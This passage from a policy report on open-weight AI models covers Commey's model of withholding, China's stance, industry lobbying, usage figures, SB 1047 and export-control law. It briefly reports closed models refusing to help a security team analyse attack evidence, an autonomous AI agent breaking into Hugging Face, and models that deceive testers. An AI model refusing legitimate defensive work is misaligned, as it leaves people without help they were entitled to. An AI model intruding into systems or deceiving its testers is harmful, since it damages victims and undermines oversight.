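| 80% | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| 95% | 1.2 | −3.8 |

If enough foreign developers publish their weights, for whatever reason, a restriction by one government achieves little. This is one way openness can make a later restriction harder to justify, even if nobody feels bound by a norm.

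The example probably overstates the damage competition does. It assumes the foreign model would arrive immediately, but judging by the measured gaps, a leading American developer would usually be a few months ahead, and defenders could use those months. A comparable foreign model might also have better safeguards, or lack the ability that made the first one dangerous.

### Who gets delayed

The waiting example treats all potential users of the model alike. A real restriction delays some people more than others, and could delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to work out when these unequal delays make withholding a mistake.

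Commey considers a laboratory that has built a model with both helpful and harmful uses. If the laboratory withholds the model, states, criminal organisations and other sophisticated adversaries will look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train their own model on its outputs (distillation) or use a competitor's release. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, can look for a substitute too, but they often have less money and stricter rules to follow. Opportunists have few resources and become dangerous mainly when a capable model is free and easy to obtain.

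The time each group needs to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution, like the stages in Heesen's model. Sophisticated adversaries find one at rate λ<sub>S</sub> and defenders at rate λ<sub>D</sub>, so the average search takes 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which give averages of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders.

Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. At the illustrative rates, after one year of restriction, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights raises both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

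Publishing the weights still helps adversaries, and it helps opportunists more, because they would probably never have found a substitute. Whether society should prefer open release depends on how much harm each group causes and prevents with its new access.

Commey's main result is a threshold for λ<sub>S</sub>. Let L be the amount by which open release would be worse than controlled access if adversaries could never find a substitute. Let H be the total harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Both figures discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, so that later harm counts for less. In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to adversaries' access, open release is better when

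λ<sub>S</sub> > ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = L / H.

The faster adversaries can find a substitute, the less harm a restriction prevents. Commey sets ρ at 0.35. If L is half of H, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so open release is better when adversaries would take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If L is 80% of H, that limit falls to about nine months. If L is greater than H, controlled access is better however fast adversaries are. If L is negative, open release is better even if they would never find a substitute.

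Commey distinguishes adversaries' search time from the gap between open and closed models, because an intelligence service may steal a model long before an equally good open one appears, and other groups may take months to put a downloaded model to use.

The full version of Commey's model compares four policies:

- The laboratory keeps control of access permanently.
- Selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets it later.
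- The laboratory publishes the weights at once with safeguards.
- The laboratory publishes them at once with hardly any safeguards.

With the illustrative values, early access for defenders is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control is clearly worse than either, and release without safeguards is worst. Safeguards help in the model even though sophisticated users can remove them, because they deter some opportunists.

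Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release without safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, release with safeguards was best in 33% of cases and permanent control in 32%.

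Several conditions would overturn the case for release. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ<sub>D</sub> = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.2), publication adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders over a year. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, they can gain more from release than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the lowest levels of misuse by opportunists, but in 38% of those with the highest. A large enough penalty for being unable to recall the weights would also favour control.

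Giving defenders early access does not guarantee protection either. Defenders have to put defences in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. An unlimited head start would hardly do better, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first.

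Commey describes one real case in which restrictions hindered a defender. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused, apparently because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case illustrates the problem well but is a weak argument for general publication because, as Commey points out, emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy of a model or have special access to a closed one.

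None of the main values in Commey's model comes from data. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders need to find a substitute, or how many opportunists act only because an AI model is free. Commey's model also assumes that each group searches independently, so it leaves out events, such as a leak, that would help everyone at once. It is more useful for identifying what a disagreement depends on than for settling it.

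Commey analyses one release at a time, so the model doesn't include a norm of publishing. A history of open release could still matter, because other developers' releases are one route to a substitute. Each capable open model raises λ<sub>S</sub> for later closed models of similar ability, which weakens the case for withholding them. It also raises λ<sub>D</sub>, so defenders lose less if a later model stays closed.

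### Why China permits open release

A restriction in the United States or Europe would achieve much more if China, the source of most leading open models, adopted one too. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes what China has gained by allowing these releases, which it has the power to stop.

DeepSeek's open model, released in January 2025, showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than most people had realised, probably including many Chinese officials. Since then, open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, and they may bring customers to China's cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investment and staff. They suit companies that have too few chips to serve users easily while training the next model, because people who download the weights provide their own hardware. Open models also put pressure on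 the prices American companies charge.

These are all commercial or national interests. They give Beijing good reasons to allow open release for now, but little reason to tolerate a release it expects to do China serious harm.

President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). He spoke the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Some observers took his remarks as a promise to keep releasing models whatever the risk.

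Webster thinks they read too much into what Xi said about openness. Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. His phrase for openness came from a 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

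Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban, because people in China have to verify their identity to reach a large audience online, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did warn in September 2026 that AI could endanger China's political and ideological security. But the examples Chen gave were Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which are closed.

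A threat to China's computer systems is a more likely reason for a ban. An open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese targets, and a disaster involving a Chinese model would damage China's reputation. But attackers also need skill and computing power. China already considers itself vulnerable to foreign hackers, so Webster thinks it is hard to say how capable a model would have to be to change officials' minds.

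Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon might alarm policymakers. They could respond with something milder than a ban, such as requiring developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

Officials may also believe it is safe to wait. Chinese models trail American ones, so any unexpected danger should appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This plan is reasonable for dangers that are obvious as soon as they appear, but it works much less well for abilities that testers find only months after release, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3.

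China's existing rules give it little control over what happens abroad. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that the binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. A newer framework covers dangers such as models that deceive their testers or improve themselves, but it is only guidance.

Beijing has been considering stronger controls since the summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Huang and Li, in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*, wrote that the options included a stricter review before release. If the review found sensitive technology, officials could make the developer postpone publication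 or exclude foreign users. Officials worried that adversaries might use shared technology against China.

The draft export controls followed in October, with a size threshold that a new model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants it known that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. The automatic licences that the draft offers for some open-source exports fit this reading. They would preserve the commercial benefits of openness and still give officials a procedure for refusing a release, which a government that felt bound by a norm of openness would have less reason to create.

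The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, and open models may have been on the agenda. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites American media reports that the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups was one of three AI topics planned for the leaders' summit in Beijing in May. The two governments held talks in September, while China was promoting its open models to other countries. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls these talks their first AI dialogue. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has announced a joint rule on open weights.

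In the waiting example, such a rule would raise the gain from waiting from 4.6 to about 16 if it reduced the chance of a comparable foreign model from 80% to 30%. The Wire China article argues that open models are an unusually promising subject for an agreement because researchers in either country can download the weights and check whether they meet a shared standard. But this check is possible only after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model. To prevent a dangerous release, each government would have to trust the other's tests or let foreign inspectors examine unpublished weights.

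## Who comes to depend on open weights

The Chinese government tolerates open release largely because Chinese companies gain from it. Companies elsewhere gain too, and in a democracy they can lobby against a rule that would cost them money. Each release attracts users and businesses, so a government that later proposes a restriction faces more opponents.

### From free weights to a lobby

Low prices attract the first large users. The American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and at that volume cost becomes critical. According to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. It has fine-tuned them on its own data, and it could not simply carry that investment over to a closed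 model. The payments company Stripe reduced its cost of running models by 73% by serving open ones itself, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), an article on a Mozilla report.

Other companies earn money from open-weight models they didn't train. Cloud companies rent out the machines, and hosts run the models for customers who don't want to do it themselves. OpenRouter passes requests to many models and keeps about 5% of what customers pay. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million.

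These companies can estimate how much they could lose from a rule against publishing weights. The rule would benefit everyone by lowering the chance of some attack or accident, but the people it saved would never know that it had.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this gives the companies an advantage. People benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so most members of a large group leave the work to someone else. In a small group, one member may have so much at stake that it will pay for the campaign alone.

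Suppose a restriction would save 340 million Americans $4 billion a year in expected damage and cost five hosting companies $200 million each. The country would be much better off with the rule, but the average person would gain about $12 a year, and one letter to a legislator would hardly change the chance of getting it. A host could profitably spend $10 million fighting the rule if this raised the chance of defeating it by more than five percentage points.

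By the same reasoning, most users of open models won't lobby either, because they are numerous and each has little to lose. Olson's account implies that chip makers, cloud companies and investors will do most of the organising. The industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon signed, fits this. A large group can still organise if someone else pays, as philanthropists do for several organisations that campaign for AI safety.

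### Why Nvidia gains from free models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company that sells ink would like printers to be free. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when the models cost less.

Suppose a closed developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $3 of that on chips. Customers buy 100 million tokens for $1,000, of which $300 goes to chips. An open model then lowers the price to $4, with chips still costing $3, so customers buy 250 million tokens. They still spend $1,000, but $750 of it now goes to chips.

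Nvidia would lose if the open model needed much less computing. If a million tokens required only $1 of chips, the same customers would spend only $250 on chips. Investors feared something like this in January 2025, when DeepSeek's release of its R1 model led to Nvidia losing almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Growth in use has more than made up for such savings so far. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of closed models from the top four American laboratories on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after R1 came out. Their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23% in the same period, which implies that total traffic grew about a hundredfold. Some of this growth came from OpenRouter winning customers, but cheap open models didn't shrink the market.

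Nvidia also has a reason to prefer open models to equally cheap closed ones. Google runs its closed models on chips it designs itself, whereas people who download a model usually run it on Nvidia's. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* notes that Nvidia still dominates the hardware used for Chinese open models.

OpenRouter's interest is more mixed because it takes a percentage of the price, so it earns more per token when customers use an expensive closed model. Sacra estimates that its earnings per token fell by about 60%. If a restriction pushed customers back to closed models, OpenRouter would lose some traffic but earn more per token on the rest.

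Developers of open models also depend on their users. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated that the immediate benefits to companies of opening their models cover less than half of the immediate costs. They think developers recover the rest later by learning from people who adapt the model and using this to improve the next one. If so, a developer would lose users if its model were restricted, and its future models would be worse.

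But Jamison and Yu infer this long-term gain rather than observe it. They assume that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness, so they attribute any openness that short-term returns cannot explain to future returns. A company that published at a loss because its engineers believed in openness would look the same in their results as one that expected to profit later.

### How much people use open models

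Downloads are the most widely quoted measure of use and one of the hardest to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million.

In this count, a download is any request for a model's files. A program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that saves one copy and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds in the five years to August 2025. Even then, many of the downloads came from outdated software that kept loading old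 models nobody was really using. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users in 2025.

Derived models are better evidence of dependence, because someone had to work on each one. By the summer of 2026 people had published 151,448 models based on Qwen and were adding about 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Many of these are compressed copies or abandoned experiments. Lambert and Brand excluded copies repackaged for home computers and models with five downloads or fewer, and still found that 69% of new derived models in February 2026 were based on Qwen.

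Press reports that open models have overtaken closed ones mostly go back to Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway connects its customers' applications to models. For example, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported figures of 62% and 54%, which are open models' shares of the gateway's tokens on two single days, 22 and 25 August 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported a share of 56% for the whole month. The share was 7% in December 2025. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* gives the September figures.

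| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of Vercel's tokens | Share of estimated spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | 23% |

In its July figures, Vercel counted only four developers as open (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and valued every request at the developer's list price, according to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The figures leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines. The gateway's customers rent open models much as they would closed ones, and most probably have no copy of the weights.

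OpenRouter's traffic has also shifted toward open models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that closed models processed 70% of them on average. By mid-2026, according to the Mozilla report, open models processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts their share of the money spent there at only about 15%, roughly a third of their share of tokens. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter attracts people looking for models they can't easily get elsewhere. Its figures also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

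The proportion of companies that use open models is smaller still. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which handles business expenses. Of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI in July 2026, 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in June. A few heavy users evidently account for much of the traffic. A legislator would notice the number of companies and the money they stand to lose more than the number of tokens.

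In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI features to their applications used open models, though most of these used closed ones too. The 29% who used only open models have the most to lose from a restriction.

Even companies that depend on open weights might be able to switch models. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a three-week export suspension, its daily traffic on the gateway soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Most of the earlier customers had apparently found something else. But companies choose a gateway because it makes switching easy, and AT&T would find it harder to replace models it has fine-tuned.

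### The r/LocalLLaMA forum

People who run models at home rarely show up in traffic figures, but they discuss their reasons on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 most relevant to their questions and selected the posts with the most comments. One researcher then read this sample and grouped the opinions by theme, discussing difficult cases with the rest of the team. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. It describes the range of opinion on the forum but doesn't estimate how common each view is. The sample probably contains more argument than is usual on the forum, because it was drawn from the busiest threads.

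Members' reasons for using open models were mostly practical. One had built a process around a closed model, and it broke after the developer changed the model without warning. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Some disliked the safety filters on closed models, which interfered with horror stories and erotic role-play. Members also complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable.

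Many members cared more about what they could do with a model than whether it met a strict definition of open source. They knew that Meta had commercial reasons for publishing Llama and didn't object. Some had commercial motives too, since they sold customised models to businesses.

The forum's members also had a norm of sharing, at least among themselves. They praised people who gave away useful tools, and the makers of two applications published their code after an enthusiastic response. This praise resembles the informal reward that Bicchieri considers part of a social norm. Members can use it to influence a hobbyist who wants their approval much more easily than they can influence Alibaba.

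Some members believed that companies released weights partly to forestall regulation. One member said companies were "preemptively making any legislation against AI a lot harder", because "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are in circulation. The claim about enforcement is roughly true of models that people already have, but not of models not yet released. Lee and colleagues studied users, so they have no evidence on whether companies had this motive. But the belief could discourage legislators even if it is mistaken.

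Members also expected that removing models from trusted websites would drive people to less secure sources, such as anonymous file-sharing networks. They saw little point in regulating to stop criminals, who they thought would cause harm with or without open models. They complained about a California bill whose "kill switch" they considered incompatible with open release.

### California's SB 1047

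SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, set off the first large political campaign in defence of open weights. In its later versions, the bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The restriction was conditional, so a developer could still have published weights if it had taken enough care.

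Open developers' main objections were that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded, and that the bill made them take precautions against harm from modified versions, which they had no way to monitor.

Wiener changed the bill to meet some of these objections. One amendment clarified that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled. Under another, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would not count as a developer. In August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic, Wiener also dropped a planned state agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

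These concessions helped Meta's users more than Meta itself. If someone spent $1 million making a future Llama model dangerous, Meta could still be responsible for failing to take reasonable care. A supporter of the bill would reply that this was the purpose, because publishing the weights makes such changes possible and only Meta can test for them beforehand.

The bill's opponents included Meta, Google, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator. Olson would have expected most of them to oppose it. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in many young AI companies, including the open developer Mistral, and could lose money on all of them at once. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. She had just founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but university laboratories do rely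 on open models, and many academics without such ties agreed with her. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

Many start-ups joined the campaign to defend access to models that did not exist yet. The bill would not have taken anything away from them immediately. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, less than 40% of the threshold.

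The bill also had well-known supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model a few months earlier. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers of the legislature passed it by about three to one, which doesn't fit the idea that concentrated interests always win. But the companies opposing it then needed to persuade only Governor Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September.

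Less than two weeks before his veto, Newsom spoke at a business conference of a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. His veto message did not mention open weights. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also worried about holding back innovation in a state home to most of the leading AI companies.

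Open weights clearly affected the wording of SB 1047 and probably contributed to its veto. They gave the large companies allies who could not easily be dismissed as big firms protecting their profits. But OpenAI and Google opposed the bill while keeping their best models closed, and their main arguments, that the rules were vague and that such matters belonged to Congress, would have applied even if no one had ever published a model. Newsom might well have vetoed the bill without any opposition based on open weights. SB 1047 is therefore better evidence that open weights can add to a bill's opponents than that they can defeat it.

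### Who would lose from a rule on future models

If future frontier models were restricted, existing users would keep the copies they have. Most could also still download new models, because most people don't use the largest ones. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while China's draft export controls have a threshold of two trillion. The Mozilla report gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with models that run on their own devices, which a rule about frontier models would not prevent.

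Users with more demanding work have less reason to be satisfied with old copies. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that more than half of language model requests on Vercel's gateway go to models less than two months old. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams that used it have moved to another. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* puts a model's half-life on the gateway at about six weeks. These teams switch unusually often, as Clubic points out, but any company that competes on the quality of its AI will want the next model.

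Without new open models, such a company would have to pay more or accept worse results. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that closed tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open ones on Vercel's gateway, but this overstates the added cost because customers often give easier work to cheap models. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models 70–90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability. At those prices, a company that spends $1 million a year on open models would pay between $3.3 million and $10 million for closed ones that did the same work. It would have a strong reason to object to losing new open models, even though it could still use its existing copies.

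Spending on strong open models was still small in the summer of 2026. The latest models from Moonshot and Z.ai were the first open ones to take much work from closed models on Vercel's gateway. The two companies accounted for more than 90% of July's growth in open models' share of spending, which rose from 8.6% that month to 23% two months later. If companies build products on these models, as AT&T has done, a restriction on their successors will have many more opponents than it would have had in the spring.

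## How openness is written into law

Existing law already gives some support to companies and users who oppose restrictions on open weights. Governments that write rules for AI models often exempt those whose weights are public, because officials see little reason to burden people who are giving something away. A government that later wants to restrict open release has to narrow or repeal the exemption, and by then some people will depend on it.

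When the law protects open release, how hard it is to restrict later depends on who can change that law. An agency can amend its own regulation, but changing a statute requires a vote of the legislature, and neither body can overrule a constitutional right.

### Published information in export controls

American export controls cover software and technology as well as physical goods. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send some of these abroad. The regulations exclude nearly all published information, including anything on a website that the public can freely read and copy. A company can therefore export a published textbook on chip design without a licence, but may need one for its private design notes.

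In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS applied this principle to AI. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a new worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the control did not cover open-weight models.

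Some closed models built on published weights also needed no licence. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a company could add 10<sup>25</sup> operations of its own training to published weights, or 10% of the training operations if that was more, without needing a licence. If a developer had published a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, another company could have used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and exported the result as a closed model.

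BIS justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The same reasoning would allow it to end the exemption if the risks grew.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) gives two more reasons for the exemption. Officials had little evidence that existing open models made America's adversaries much more capable. They also recognised that they could not keep open weights from foreigners without restricting Americans. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, and people everywhere use sites such as Hugging Face. An export control on open weights would therefore effectively ban publishing them.

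The Trump administration dropped the January 2025 rule before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In February 2026 BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The change made little difference to open weights, because the older exclusion for published information still covered them.

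The exemption was popular even with people who disliked the rest of the rule. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* singled it out as the part the government got right, because poorer countries need models that are cheap and easy to adapt. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls open-source AI a notable exclusion from several American AI policies.

Developers of closed models have no such protection. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a private letter to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Such export controls give a developer some reason to publish a model's weights early, since the government loses most of its power over them once they are public.

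But BIS can make exceptions to the exclusion for published information, as it did in 2020 when it began controlling the online posting of certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of the most capable models without a vote in Congress. It could also act quickly, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual duty to consult the public first. The exclusion is therefore a weak legal barrier to restriction, though the companies that benefit from it could make it politically difficult to remove.

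Such an exception would work best before a model's weights are published. Khawam thinks export controls can still work on weights that are already public if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes the related argument about bans that most people would get a dangerous model from Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies.

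### Europe's conditional relief

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some requirements. A developer of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

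Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. On this reading, neither Meta's Llama licence nor Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max qualifies. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers who charge for their models cannot use the exemptions either.

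The relief also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, although the developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as many. The developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

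The Act doesn't forbid publishing a model that poses systemic risk, but the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order would have little effect on an open model unless it came before publication.

European regulators can act on the most capable open models without waiting for legislators to repeal the exemption, because under the original law it does not extend to models with systemic risk. The Commission can also adjust the threshold for systemic risk as technology changes, without new legislation. The law shows that a government can favour openness for ordinary models and still keep the power to restrict dangerous ones.

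### Official advice in the United States

American support for open weights rests more on official advice than on statute. In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for a report on open weights. During the consultation, the Abundance Institute (2024), a think tank, argued that the government did not need to distinguish open from closed models, because danger depends mainly on how people use a model.

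In a July 2024 report, NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks and benefits, compare it with agreed thresholds, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights.

Supporters of openness tend to quote only the first half of this advice. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an article by members of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that NTIA found the marginal risks of open models too small to justify restrictions. (Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what other tools already make possible.) This was true of the models available in 2024, but the article leaves out the plan for later restriction, so a reader could easily mistake a temporary finding for a permanent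 one.

The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set out to encourage open models. The administration promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to promote open models among small businesses. The plan called the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". In it, the administration also asked CAISI, the government's testing body, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

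Neither document binds a later government. A president could replace the Action Plan, and NTIA's report was only a recommendation. They work more like norms, because an official who proposes a restriction must explain what has changed or why earlier officials of both parties were wrong. This is fairly easy under NTIA's approach, which treats new evidence as a reason to reconsider, and harder under the Action Plan, which emphasises the developer's choice.

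### State laws that treat open and closed models alike

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI whose requirements depend on a developer's size and the computing power it uses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they deploy a new one.

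The text makes no exception for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Its one small allowance for openness is that developers must describe how they protect weights from theft only if those weights are unreleased. This avoids requiring them to guard files that anyone can download.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses much the same definitions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed this ban. The ban would have restricted open release without lawmakers having to repeal an exemption first.

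Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also puts its main duties on large frontier developers and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer followed its own safety plan before publishing a model's weights.

These laws allow open release but place conditions on it. A developer in California may publish a dangerous model if it has met its reporting duties and kept to its plan. The revenue limit exempts smaller developers from most of these duties. Moonshot's revenue in mid-2026 was low enough for this exemption, although it published the world's strongest open model.

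After SB 1047, California's legislature reduced the duties for everyone rather than exempting open weights to avoid another fight. A future legislature that wanted stricter rules could add them to SB 53 without first removing an exemption for open developers.

Developers who publish weights may still carry less legal risk than those who sell access, even where no statute protects them. Nobel and colleagues explain that open licences almost always disclaim responsibility for harm, and that developers can argue they had no control over what strangers did with their models. Publishing weights may therefore be the safest kind of release for the developer in court, although it is the hardest to reverse. A legislature could change this by letting people harmed by reckless publication sue for compensation, but such a rule might ruin volunteers and small teams that cannot afford a lawsuit.

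### Bills that would promote or require openness

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to support open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the bill, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee. There is no sign of a later vote.

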